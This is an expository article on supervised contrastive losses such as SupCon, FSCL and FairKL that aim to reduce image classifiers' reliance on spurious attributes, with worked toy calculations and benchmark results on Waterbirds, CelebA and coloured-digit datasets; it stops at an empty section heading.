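# Contrastive losses that reduce an image classifier's reliance on spurious attributes

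## What is a spurious attribute, and how does a contrastive loss compare images?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns from labelled examples, and training strengthens its reliance on whatever in those examples predicts the label. A spurious attribute is a property that correlates with the class in the training data but does not define it, such as the grass behind a cow. Classifiers that rely on such attributes do well on typical photographs but badly on exceptions. Since about 2021, researchers have developed a family of remedies that use a contrastive loss to compare pairs of images. The loss trains the network to produce similar internal descriptions of two images that show the same class against different backgrounds, and dissimilar descriptions of two images that show different classes against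 the same background.

### Cows on grass, camels on sand

The usual illustration is a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige landscapes "camel", without learning anything about either animal. Something similar happens in practice. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) shows an image-tagging system's output for three photographs of cows. The system tagged a cow on an alpine pasture as "cow" with a score of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top tags were "water", "beach" and "seashore", and for another seaside photograph it gave the tag "mammal" but not "cow". These three photographs illustrate the error, but they are only anecdotal evidence.

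In the version of this example in *Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022), 90% of the cows stand on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. If there are equal numbers of each animal, a classifier that uses only the ground gets 90% of all images right but misclassifies every cow on sand. Accuracy on a test set with the same mix of images doesn't reveal this failure unless someone breaks it down by animal and background.

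The *class* is what the classifier should name, here cow or camel. The *spurious attribute* is the ground, which papers also call the bias or the shortcut. In *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019) suggest a test for whether an attribute is spurious, which is that changing it should not change the class. For example, a frog moved from a swamp to a desert is still a frog. A *group* is all images with one combination of class and attribute, so two animals and two kinds of ground make four groups. An image is *bias-aligned* if its attribute follows the correlation that dominates the training data and *bias-conflicting* if it breaks that correlation. Here, cows on grass and camels on sand are bias-aligned, and the other two groups are bias-conflicting. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction for birds and their backgrounds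 in *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*.

Ordinary training looks for the network weights that give the lowest average loss over the training images. Its formal name is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with parameters $\theta$, $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its class, and $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the prediction gets worse. Every image has the same weight in the sum. Cows on sand are 5% of the images in the example, so the ERM objective gives them 5% of the weight.

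*Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. *Unbiased accuracy* is the accuracy averaged over the groups, or measured on test data in which class and attribute are uncorrelated. The ground-only classifier has an average accuracy of 90%, an unbiased accuracy of 50% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. A classifier that scores 100% on three groups and 20% on the fourth has an unbiased accuracy of 80% but a worst-group accuracy of 20%, so readers can't compare one paper's unbiased accuracy with another's worst-group accuracy.

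### From an image to a vector

A classification network has an *encoder*, which turns an image into a vector called the *embedding*, and a final layer, which turns the embedding into a score for each class. Ordinary training compares the scores with the correct label, whereas a contrastive loss compares embeddings with each other, so it directly affects which images the encoder places close together.

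There is some reason to intervene on the embeddings. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network with ERM to recognise coloured digits. When colour and digit were uncorrelated, the embeddings depended mainly on the digit. When 95% of the training digits had the colour associated with their class, the embeddings depended heavily on colour, although the network was trained only to predict the digit.

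Most contrastive losses scale each embedding to length 1 before comparing it with another, which gives the *normalised embedding* $z$. The inner product $z_i \cdot z_j$ of two normalised embeddings is their *cosine similarity*. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The squared distance between them is $2 - 2\,z_i \cdot z_j$, so raising the similarity is equivalent to reducing the distance.

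The loss then divides each similarity by a positive number $\tau$, the *temperature*, and exponentiates the result. The temperature determines how much more a close neighbour counts than a distant one. If two images have similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the image under comparison, the closer one counts about 1.5 times as much as the other at a temperature of 1 ($e^{0.4}$), and about 55 times as much at a temperature of 0.1 ($e^{4}$). A low temperature therefore concentrates the loss on the images that the encoder currently places nearest.

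### The SupCon loss, term by term

Most methods in this field start from the supervised contrastive loss, or SupCon. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla, Teterwak et al., 2020) introduced it as an alternative to the usual classification loss. The paper aimed to improve accuracy on standard benchmarks such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and was not concerned with spurious attributes.

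For each batch of training images, the procedure makes two randomly altered copies of every image and passes all the copies through the encoder, which outputs 2,048 numbers per copy in the experiments by Khosla and colleagues. A small projection network reduces these to 128 numbers, and the loss applies to the shorter vectors. After training, Khosla and colleagues discard the projection network, freeze the encoder and fit a linear classifier on its output.

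For one image $i$, the *anchor*, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = \frac{-1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{k \in A(i)} \exp(z_i \cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

and the total loss is the sum over all anchors in the batch. The parts are as follows.

- $A(i)$ is every image in the batch except the anchor itself.
- $P(i)$ is the set of *positives*: the images in $A(i)$ that have the anchor's class, including the anchor's own altered copy. $|P(i)|$ is their number. The remaining images in $A(i)$ are the *negatives*.
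- The numerator is large when the anchor and the positive $p$ are similar.
- The denominator adds up the same quantity over all other images, positives and negatives alike. The fraction is thus the share of the anchor's total similarity that goes to $p$, and it lies between 0 and 1.
- The negative logarithm turns a share near 1 into a loss near 0, and a tiny share into a large loss.
- The factor in front averages over the positives, so that an anchor from a common class does not count for more merely because it has more of them.

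When Khosla and colleagues moved that average inside the logarithm, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.7% to 67.4%. They used a temperature of 0.1 throughout, and found that lower temperatures generally helped until they caused numerical instability.

In an invented example, the anchor is a cow on grass, and the batch holds one other image from each group (leaving aside the altered copies). The encoder so far responds mostly to the ground, so the anchor's similarity is 0.9 to the other cow on grass, 0.8 to the camel on grass, 0.2 to the cow on sand and 0.1 to the camel on sand. At a temperature of 0.1, the exponentials are roughly 8,103, 2,981, 7.4 and 2.7, for a total of about 11,094. The other cow on grass has a 0.73 share of this total, which gives a loss of 0.31, and the cow on sand has a 0.0007 share, which gives a loss of 7.3. The anchor's loss is the mean of the two, about 3.8, and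 nearly all of it comes from the cow on sand.

The gradient, which determines how training moves the anchor's embedding, is just as lopsided. In the derivation by Khosla and colleagues, a negative pushes the anchor away with a weight equal to its share, and a positive attracts the anchor with a weight of $1/|P(i)|$ minus its share. In the example, the camel on grass pushes with a weight of 0.27 and the camel on sand with a weight of almost zero. The cow on sand attracts with a weight of 0.5. The other cow on grass has a negative weight, −0.23, because its share already exceeds 0.5, so the loss moves the anchor slightly away from it. Khosla and colleagues describe a general pattern in which the loss inherently gives more weight to *hard* positives and negatives, meaning same-class images that the encoder places far from the anchor and other-class images that it places close by.

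### Four kinds of pair

The formula depends only on whether two images share a class. If we also consider whether they share the spurious attribute, an anchor can relate to another image in four ways. The table shows these for an anchor that is a cow on grass. The last column gives the share of all other images that fall into each group, assuming the 90% figures above and equally many cows and camels.

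| Pair | Other image | Role in SupCon | Similarity if the encoder registers only the ground | Share of other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same class, same attribute | cow on grass | positive | high | 45% |
| Same class, different attribute | cow on sand | positive | low | 5% |
| Different class, same attribute (a *bias-sharing pair*) | camel on grass | negative | high | 5% |
| Different class, different attribute | camel on sand | negative | low | 45% |

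An encoder that registers only the ground already satisfies the loss for nine out of ten partners, so SupCon can keep the shortcut. Such an encoder fails on same-class pairs with different attributes and on bias-sharing pairs. If the anchor is a cow on sand, these make up 90% of the anchor's pairs, but only one anchor in ten is bias-conflicting.

The invented batch above, with one image from each group, was therefore more favorable than a typical batch. Methods that target spurious attributes mostly keep the form of the SupCon loss but change which images enter it or how they are weighted. For instance, Zhang and colleagues choose an anchor's positives from images of its class that seem to differ from it in the spurious attribute, and its negatives from images of other classes that seem to share that attribute.

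The term "debiased contrastive learning" usually refers to correcting the loss for negatives that belong to the anchor's class, not to reducing reliance on spurious attributes. Some randomly drawn negatives are of this kind when training without labels, and *Debiased Contrastive Learning* (Chuang, Robinson and colleagues, 2020) corrects the loss for them. *I-Con* (Alshammari, Hershey and colleagues, 2025) still uses the term in that sense.

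### The benchmarks

**Waterbirds** is the dataset closest to the cow example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The classes are waterbird and landbird, and the backgrounds are water (ocean or lake) and land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. There are 4,795 training images, and the smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, which gives a steadier estimate for the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues calculate average accuracy by weighting the groups by their proportions in the training set. An unweighted average over the test images would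 usually be lower for the same classifier.

**CelebA** is a collection of celebrity face images. The task in this literature is to tell blond from dark hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. Only about 6% of the blond people are male. Blond men appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, which is under 1% of the data but far more images than the smallest group in Waterbirds has. CelebA is the more natural test because its images aren't composites, but this also means that researchers can't create more images of blond men for the test set.

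With ERM and standard settings, a ResNet-50 (a convolutional network, here pretrained on other images) reached an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% on Waterbirds, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA. On both datasets, it correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group, including the exceptions, but it often misclassified new exceptions.

However, ERM's worst-group accuracy on a dataset depends on how the model is trained. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training on Waterbirds after a single pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. With a strong penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy was 21.3%. A method reported to improve on ERM by 25 points may therefore have been compared with a strong baseline or a very weak one.

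**Biased MNIST and Colored MNIST** add colour to MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. They are useful because the experimenter can set how strongly colour correlates with digit. In Biased MNIST, which Bahng and colleagues introduced, the colour fills the background. According to the *RC2020 Report* (2021), a reproduction of their work, each image gets the colour pre-selected for its digit with probability $\rho$ and some other colour otherwise. The unbiased test set has $\rho = 0.1$, the rate expected by chance with ten colours. When Bahng and colleagues trained a classifier in the ordinary way at $\rho = 0.999$, it achieved 100% accuracy on test images with the same correlation and 10.4% on the unbiased ones, hardly better than guessing.

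Colored MNIST varies more from paper to paper. *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (2021) colours the digit itself and makes 0.5%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the training images bias-conflicting. Lee and colleagues added a milder setting of 20%. Their ordinarily trained network had an unbiased accuracy of 34.6% when 0.5% of the images were bias-conflicting and 92.8% when 20% were, so most of the difficulty comes from having so few bias-conflicting images. Zhang and colleagues use another version, with five classes and five colours. Because of these differences, results on "coloured digits" from two papers are often not comparable.

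**UrbanCars** has two classes, urban car and country car. It also has two shortcuts, because both the background and an object placed beside the car correlate with the class. According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), the object matches the class with probability 0.95, independently of the background. If the background also matches the class 95% of the time, about 3,610 of the 4,000 training images in each class should follow both correlations, 190 should break only the background correlation, 190 should break only the object correlation, and 10 should break both.

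*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that an ERM-trained ResNet-50 had 98.5% accuracy on images with the training mix. Accuracy was 8.3 points lower on images where only the background contradicted the class, 10.1 points lower where only the object did, and 61.4 points lower where both did. Worst-group accuracy was 20.0%. When only one cue was misleading, the network could apparently still use the other. This makes UrbanCars a hard case for losses built on pairs, because two urban cars with different backgrounds may well have the same object beside them, and pulling those two together does not reduce the encoder's reliance on the object.

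## Why does ordinary supervised contrastive learning keep the shortcut, and what corrects it?

The toy calculation below uses invented embeddings to illustrate how strongly SupCon penalises an encoder that captures only the spurious attribute, and how much the penalty changes with a different choice of pairs.

### A toy calculation

Suppose two classes have equal size, the attribute has two values, and a share $p$ of the images in each class is bias-aligned. The encoder places every image at one of two opposite points on the unit sphere, so any two images have a similarity of 1 or −1. The *class-only* embedding puts all cows at one point and all camels at the other, while the *attribute-only* embedding separates images with grass from images with sand in the same way. The penalty on the shortcut is the SupCon loss of the attribute-only embedding minus that of the class-only embedding.

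1. The logarithm in SupCon splits an anchor's loss into two terms (the index $j$ runs over the positives, since $p$ is now a share):

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j\in P(i)} z_i\cdot z_j \;+\; \log\sum_{k\in A(i)}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)$$

2. The term with the logarithm is the same for both embeddings. In a large batch, half of the other images are at the anchor's point and half are at the opposite point, because classes and attribute values are both balanced.
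3. What remains is the mean similarity between the anchor and its positives. In the class-only embedding it is 1.
4. In the attribute-only embedding it depends on how often two images of one class have the same attribute. They share it with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$ and differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the mean similarity is $1-4p(1-p)$.
5. The penalty is therefore

$$\frac{1-\big(1-4p(1-p)\big)}{\tau}=\frac{4p(1-p)}{\tau}.$$

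At a temperature of 0.5, the average penalty per anchor is 0.38 for $p = 0.95$ and 0.04 for $p = 0.995$. Half of the 0.38 comes from the 5% of anchors that are bias-conflicting. Each of them has a penalty of 3.8, compared with 0.2 for a bias-aligned anchor.

Suppose instead that every positive differs from the anchor in the attribute, every negative shares it, and there are equal numbers of each. The class-only embedding gives positives a similarity of 1 and negatives −1, and the attribute-only embedding does the reverse. The logarithm again covers equal numbers of images at 1 and −1 under both embeddings, so it cancels. The penalty is $(1-(-1))/\tau = 2/\tau$, which is 4 at a temperature of 0.5, whatever the value of $p$. Lower temperatures raise both this penalty and ordinary SupCon's, but ordinary SupCon's stays $2p(1-p)$ times as large, which is about a tenth at $p = 0.95$ and a hundredth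 at $p = 0.995$.

This shows that the training signal is weak, but the class-only embedding still has the lower loss as long as there are any bias-conflicting images. An optimiser that reached SupCon's minimum on this toy data would discard the attribute, so the weak signal alone doesn't explain why trained encoders keep it.

### Feature suppression

Part of the explanation may be *feature suppression*, in which an encoder uses some of the predictive features in its data and ignores others. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) defines a feature as suppressed if the encoder's embeddings have the same distribution for every value of that feature. The paper studies InfoNCE, a contrastive loss for training without class labels. In InfoNCE, the anchor's only positive is an altered copy of the same image, and the negatives are random other images.

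With infinitely many negatives, the InfoNCE loss splits into a term that pulls the two copies of an image together and a term that spreads all images over the sphere. An encoder can spread the images using any feature that varies evenly enough. Robinson and colleagues prove that if the features are independent and each is uniformly distributed on a sphere, then for any given feature, some encoder that suppresses it and another that distinguishes its values both minimise the loss. Optimising the loss better therefore may not recover a suppressed feature. *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) also attributes feature suppression to the spreading term.

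Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders with different settings on Trifeature, a set of synthetic images that vary in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower InfoNCE loss tended to make fewer errors on colour but more errors on shape and texture. Lower temperatures and harder negatives reduced errors on shape and texture but increased errors on colour.

Unlike InfoNCE, SupCon chooses positives by class, so encoding the class and encoding the attribute don't reduce the loss equally. In the toy example, the difference nearly vanishes only as $p$ approaches 1. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) give a theory for the supervised case in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*. In their model, an image is the sum of a class feature, a subclass feature, an irrelevant feature and noise. The encoder is linear, and the loss is a "spectral" variant of the contrastive loss, which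 is easier to analyse because it uses squares instead of exponentials.

At every minimum of this supervised loss, training images of the same class have identical embeddings, but some minimisers still separate the subclasses on new images. When the subclass feature averages zero over the data, the minimiser with the smallest weights discards it completely. So the features the encoder keeps depend on which minimum the optimiser finds, and Xue and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent prefers simpler solutions.

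Xue and colleagues treat the loss of subclasses as a failure and call it *class collapse*. But if the subclasses are cows on grass and cows on sand, a debiasing method should remove the distinction between them. In one of their experiments, a ResNet-18 learned 20 broad classes from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs with 100 finer classes. Accuracy on the finer classes rose for about 200 epochs (passes through the data) and then fell, so the encoder learned differences within a class before it discarded them. Short training might therefore leave more of the attribute in the embedding, but their theory assumes that all combinations of features are equally common, so it doesn't cover an attribute that predicts the class.

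For training without labels, they prove that the smallest-weight solution drops the class feature when the embedding has too few dimensions and other features vary more. It also drops the class feature when the random alterations disturb that feature but leave irrelevant ones intact. On CIFAR-100 images with an added irrelevant bit, class accuracy rose from 23.5% to 57.4% as they increased the model's width setting from 4 to 128. A wider model may also have more capacity in general, so the larger embedding may not explain the whole gain.

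Later theory on ordinary classifiers is mixed on whether the optimiser favours shortcuts. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights on small random batches. The true rule is an exclusive-or of two inputs, and the spurious feature, which is linear and therefore simpler, eventually suppresses the true one. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) instead concludes that gradient descent on small batches favours the correct features, while descent on the full dataset favours shortcuts. The two analyses rest on different assumptions, and neither concerns contrastive losses. None of these results proves that SupCon retains an attribute correlated with the class, but together they make it plausible that an optimiser would stop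 at the easy feature when the penalty for doing so is small.

### Negatives that share the attribute

Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification*, treat the problem as one of fairness, where the unwanted attribute is a sensitive one such as gender. They criticize SupCon because learning the sensitive attribute lowers the loss and because large groups influence the loss more than small ones.

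*Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification* argues that the attribute lowers the loss, using a theorem about an "ideally biased" dataset. The appendix defines this as a dataset with $m$ classes and $m$ attribute values, in which each class has its own dominant value that is $r$ times as common in the class as any other, with $r > m^2$. According to the theorem, if the embeddings contain more information about the attribute at one moment in training than at another, the SupCon loss is lower at that moment. The proof relies on what the appendix calls a conjecture, that images with the same attribute value, including those of the same class, become more similar as this information increases.

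The toy example supports this for an encoder that has learned nothing yet. At $p = 0.95$, it is an ideally biased dataset with $m = 2$ and $r = 19$. Compared with placing all images at a single point, the attribute-only embedding lowers the loss by 0.30 at a temperature of 0.5, and the class-only embedding lowers it by 0.68. At $p = 0.995$, the attribute-only embedding lowers it by 0.64. But moving from the class-only to the attribute-only embedding raises the loss, even though the embeddings contain more information about the attribute. The conjecture fails here because same-class images with the same attribute already had identical embeddings and can't become more similar. The theorem is therefore more convincing as a description of early training than as a claim about SupCon's minimum.

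Park and colleagues' remedy, the Fair Supervised Contrastive Loss (FSCL), keeps SupCon's positives but changes the denominator:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FSCL}} = -\sum_i \frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\in N_s(i)}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

Here $N_s(i)$ contains only the images that belong to another class and share the anchor's attribute. For a cow on grass, these are the camels on grass. If the positive is another cow on grass, all the images have the same background, so the background can't help distinguish the positive from the negatives. If the positive is a cow on sand, encoding the background makes the positive less similar to the anchor and the negatives more similar to it, which increases the loss.

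In the previous section's invented batch, the camel on grass pushed the anchor away with a weight of 0.27 under SupCon. Under FSCL it is the only negative and has a weight of 1, while each of the two cows attracts the anchor with a weight of 0.5. In the toy example with $p = 0.95$, FSCL raises the penalty on the attribute-only embedding from 0.38 to 4.38. Restricting the negatives raises the penalty only because FSCL also removes the positives from the denominator. If the positives stayed, the penalty would still be 0.38. If FSCL removed the positives but kept all the negatives, the penalty would be about 1.8.

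A theoretical result supports this choice of negatives. Robinson and colleagues prove that if the anchor, the positive and all negatives share the same value of a feature, every encoder that minimises InfoNCE suppresses that feature. The proof makes the same idealised assumptions as their other result, and FSCL doesn't always meet its condition because the positives don't always share the anchor's attribute. Suppressing a feature also makes it unavailable for tasks that need it. In work on audio, *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) similarly argues that the composition of a batch determines which attribute an encoder learns, not just how fast it learns.

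FSCL doesn't address the criticism about large groups. SupCon divides by the total number of positives, so if 95% of the cows stand on grass, the positives on grass supply 95% of the average. Large groups also supply most of the anchors. Park and colleagues therefore add a group-wise normalisation and call the result FSCL+:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FSCL+}} = -\sum_{g}\frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{i\in g}\sum_{a}\frac{1}{|P_a(i)|}\sum_{j\in P_a(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\in N_s(i)}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

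The outer sum runs over the groups $g$, and $P_a(i)$ contains the anchor's positives with attribute value $a$. Each group of anchors now has the same total weight, and so does each attribute value among the positives. In the toy example, the penalty then does not depend on $p$.

Park and colleagues tested both losses on CelebA, predicting labels such as "attractive", "big nose" and "bags under eyes" rather than blond hair, with gender or youth as the sensitive attribute. They measured fairness by *equalised odds*. For each true class, they compared how often the classifier predicted each label in the two sensitive groups, then averaged the absolute differences. The resulting gap is zero when the rates are equal. All encoders were ResNet-18s, and the contrastive methods used a temperature of 0.1. The table gives the gap and then the accuracy, both in per cent, with gender as the sensitive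 attribute.

| Method | Attractive | Big nose | Bags under eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.8 / 79.6 | 17.6 / 84.0 | 15.0 / 83.9 |
| SupCon | 30.5 / 80.5 | 20.7 / 84.6 | 20.8 / 84.3 |
| Gradient reversal | 24.9 / 77.2 | 14.0 / 82.5 | 6.7 / 81.9 |
| MFD | 7.4 / 78.0 | 7.3 / 78.0 | 8.7 / 79.0 |
| FSCL | 11.5 / 79.1 | 7.0 / 82.1 | 3.8 / 82.7 |
| FSCL+ | 6.5 / 79.1 | 4.7 / 82.9 | 3.0 / 83.4 |

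Gradient reversal trains the encoder to make the sensitive attribute harder for a second classifier to predict. MFD trains the network to imitate another network while matching the features of the sensitive groups. FSCL+ had the smallest gap in all nine label combinations that Park and colleagues tried, but it was less accurate than SupCon in eight of them, by 0.3 to 4.5 points.

The comparison between SupCon and ordinary training is less clear than the table suggests. SupCon had the larger gap in five of the nine combinations and the smaller gap in the other four, including all three with more than one target or sensitive attribute. These results show that SupCon often leaves a large gap, but not that it is generally less fair than ordinary training.

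Changing the negatives produced most of the improvement over SupCon, reducing the gap for "attractive" from 30.5 to 11.5. Group normalisation reduced it further to 6.5. Adding gradient reversal to SupCon instead reduced the gap only to 21.0 and lowered accuracy to 76.6%. Park and colleagues also measured the similarity of embeddings within each of eight groups. The standard deviation of this similarity across groups was 0.084 with FSCL and 0.038 with FSCL+, which is consistent with normalisation evening out the treatment of large and small groups.

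They obtained similar rankings on photographs of cats and dogs and on UTK Face, a set of face images. In the UTK Face training sets, men outnumbered women by two, three or four to one in one ethnic group, and women outnumbered men by the same ratio in the other. In the animal training set, black cats outnumbered white cats five to one, and white dogs outnumbered black dogs five to one. The animal experiment suggests that the method also works for attributes unrelated to fairness, although the correlation between color and species is weaker than the 95% correlation in Waterbirds.

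Later work also reweights the positives directly. *SpurCon* (2026), a method for medical images, keeps the form of SupCon and gives the highest weight to same-class pairs that differ only in the spurious cue. It gives a lower weight to pairs that agree in every attribute because they do less to suppress the cue.

### A margin between positives and negatives

Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues (2022), in *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning*, start from a geometric condition. Write $s_{ij} = z_i\cdot z_j/\tau$ for the similarity divided by the temperature. Every positive $j$ should be more similar to the anchor than every negative $k$, by at least a margin $\varepsilon$:

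$$s_{ik} - s_{ij} \le -\varepsilon \quad\text{for all } j \text{ and } k.$$

To turn this into a loss, they take the largest of $-\varepsilon$ and the differences $s_{ik}-s_{ij}$, and replace the maximum with a smooth approximation, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. For each positive, this gives

$$\log\Big(e^{-\varepsilon}+\sum_{k} e^{s_{ik}-s_{ij}}\Big) = -\log\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(s_{ij}-\varepsilon)+\sum_{k\in N(i)}\exp(s_{ik})},$$

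where $N(i)$ is the set of negatives. The sum over all positives is the loss they call ε-SupInfoNCE. Since two similarities can differ by at most 2 before division by the temperature, $\varepsilon$ can't usefully exceed $2/\tau$.

The denominator contains only one positive, whereas SupCon's contains all of them. Barbano and colleagues derive SupCon from the same condition plus a second one, $s_{it}-s_{ij}\le 0$ for every two positives $t$ and $j$. These inequalities can all hold only if every positive is equally similar to the anchor. This requirement involves no negatives, so they call it non-contrastive. They hypothesize that training satisfies it mainly for the positives that share the anchor's attribute, which are numerous and already similar, and has little effect on the others.

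The toy example also supports removing the extra positives. ε-SupInfoNCE, which removes them but keeps all the negatives, has a penalty of about 1.8 in the limit of a large batch. When exceptions are very rare, at $p = 0.995$, its penalty is only 0.30, compared with 0.04 for SupCon, so the signal is not strong.

Robinson and colleagues had arrived at almost the same loss from the theory of feature suppression. Their *implicit feature modification* subtracts a fixed amount $\delta$ from the positive's similarity and adds it to each negative's, to weaken the features the encoder currently uses. With one positive, this equals the margin loss with $\varepsilon = 2\delta/\tau$, up to a constant. On Trifeature, training on the average of this loss and ordinary InfoNCE improved recognition of colour, shape and texture at all three temperatures they tried.

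Barbano and colleagues found that the new loss, ε-SupInfoNCE, helped slightly on images without a deliberate bias. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy was 82.0% with SupCon, 82.8% with SupCon plus a margin (ε-SupCon), and 83.3% with ε-SupInfoNCE. On Biased MNIST, the two margin losses were within half a point of each other at the three weaker correlations. At the strongest, with 99.9% of the digits in their usual colour, ε-SupInfoNCE reached 33.2% on unbiased test data and ε-SupCon 24.4%. Both accuracies are far too low for a usable digit classifier, so a margin alone doesn't remove the shortcut.

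### Matching the distances: FairKL

An embedding can satisfy the margin and still retain the attribute. In the worst case Barbano and colleagues describe, same-class images that share the attribute are nearest the anchor, followed by same-class images that don't, then other-class images that share it, and finally other-class images that don't. Their additional loss term, FairKL, is meant to remove the attribute's effect on this ordering.

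Ideally, every same-class image would be equally far from the anchor, but Barbano and colleagues consider this too strict. They instead require the distances to attribute-sharing positives and to attribute-differing positives to have similar distributions. Let $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$ be the mean and variance of the distances to positives that share the attribute, and $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d^2$ those for positives that differ in it. If both distributions are normal, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is

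$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{FairKL}}=\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\sigma_s^2+(\mu_s-\mu_d)^2}{\sigma_d^2}-\log\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_d^2}-1\right].$$

FairKL is zero when both the means and the variances agree. The same constraint applies to the negatives. The full loss is $\alpha$ times ε-SupInfoNCE plus $\lambda$ times FairKL. The contrastive term is still needed because FairKL would also be zero for an embedding that ignored both class and attribute.

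FairKL calculates a separate mean for each kind of pair, so common pairs don't outweigh rare ones. In the toy example's attribute-only embedding, the squared distance is 0 for pairs that share the attribute and 4 for pairs that differ in it, whatever the value of $p$. But the rare pairs have to occur in the batch. Barbano and colleagues used batches of 256 on Biased MNIST. If such batches are random and 0.1% of the images are bias-conflicting, about 77% of batches contain none.

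FairKL matches both the means and the variances of the distances, whereas EnD, an earlier method by Tartaglione and colleagues (2021), in effect matches only the means. If all the positives that share the anchor's attribute are at a distance of 2 from the anchor, and half of those with a different attribute are at 1 and half at 3, the means are equal but the attribute still affects how the positives are ordered by distance.

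The table shows unbiased accuracy (%) on Biased MNIST for different shares of training digits with their usual colour. The figures for ordinary training and EnD come from earlier work by Hong and Yang.

| Method | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.8 | 62.5 | 79.5 | 90.8 |
| ε-SupCon | 24.4 | 74.4 | 84.1 | 91.1 |
| ε-SupInfoNCE | 33.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 91.2 |
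| EnD | 59.5 | 82.7 | 94.0 | 94.8 |
| Ordinary training + FairKL | 79.9 | 93.9 | 94.9 | 95.9 |
| ε-SupCon + FairKL | 89.5 | 95.8 | 96.3 | 96.7 |
| ε-SupInfoNCE + FairKL | 90.5 | 96.2 | 97.0 | 97.9 |

At the strongest correlation, FairKL added between 57 and 68 points to each of the three losses. With FairKL, choosing between ε-SupCon and ε-SupInfoNCE changed the result by only about one point. FairKL's explicit constraint on pairs with different attributes therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and the analysis of SupCon's extra condition matters much less in practice. The best earlier result at this correlation was 76.8%, from Hong and Yang's bias-balanced classification loss. They also proposed BiasCon, a contrastive loss that pulls together only same-class images with different attributes.

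These results depend heavily on the weights $\alpha$ and $\lambda$. In a separate test at 99.9% correlation, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and no margin, accuracy was 89.6% at $\alpha = 0.01$ but 31.6% at $\alpha = 0.1$. At 99%, the larger $\alpha$ gave higher accuracy, 96.6% compared with 95.0%. Barbano and colleagues conclude that FairKL should get relatively more weight when the correlation is stronger. Someone who doesn't know how strong the correlation is would need validation data with enough bias-conflicting images to choose these weights.

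The gains are smaller on more complex images. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, each class of small photographs usually has its own kind of corruption, such as frost. With 0.5% bias-conflicting images, ε-SupInfoNCE with FairKL reached 33.3% accuracy, compared with 30.0% for disentangled feature augmentation and 23.1% for ordinary training. With 1%, 2% or 5%, the two debiasing methods were within half a point of each other. On bFFHQ, a set of faces in which most women are young and most men are older, FairKL reached 64.8%, feature augmentation 63.9% and ordinary training 56.9%.

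Barbano and colleagues also ran tests on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where the suspected shortcut is texture and the training images have no texture labels. They used a second network to estimate how similar two images were in texture, then used the estimate to weight the pairs. Unbiased accuracy rose from 92.7% with ordinary training to 94.8%. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, rose from 30.5% to 35.7%.

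## Should two images that share both class and spurious attribute be pushed apart?

Losses built for this problem pull an image of a cow on grass towards one of a cow on sand, but they differ in how they treat a second cow on grass. The two cows on grass must be near each other for classification to work, and both SupCon and FSCL pull them together. But most same-class pairs share the attribute, and pulling those pairs together mostly trains the encoder to respond to the ground. Correct-N-Contrast leaves such pairs out, while EnD and BiasCon, two losses from 2021 that use attribute labels, push them apart.

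### EnD

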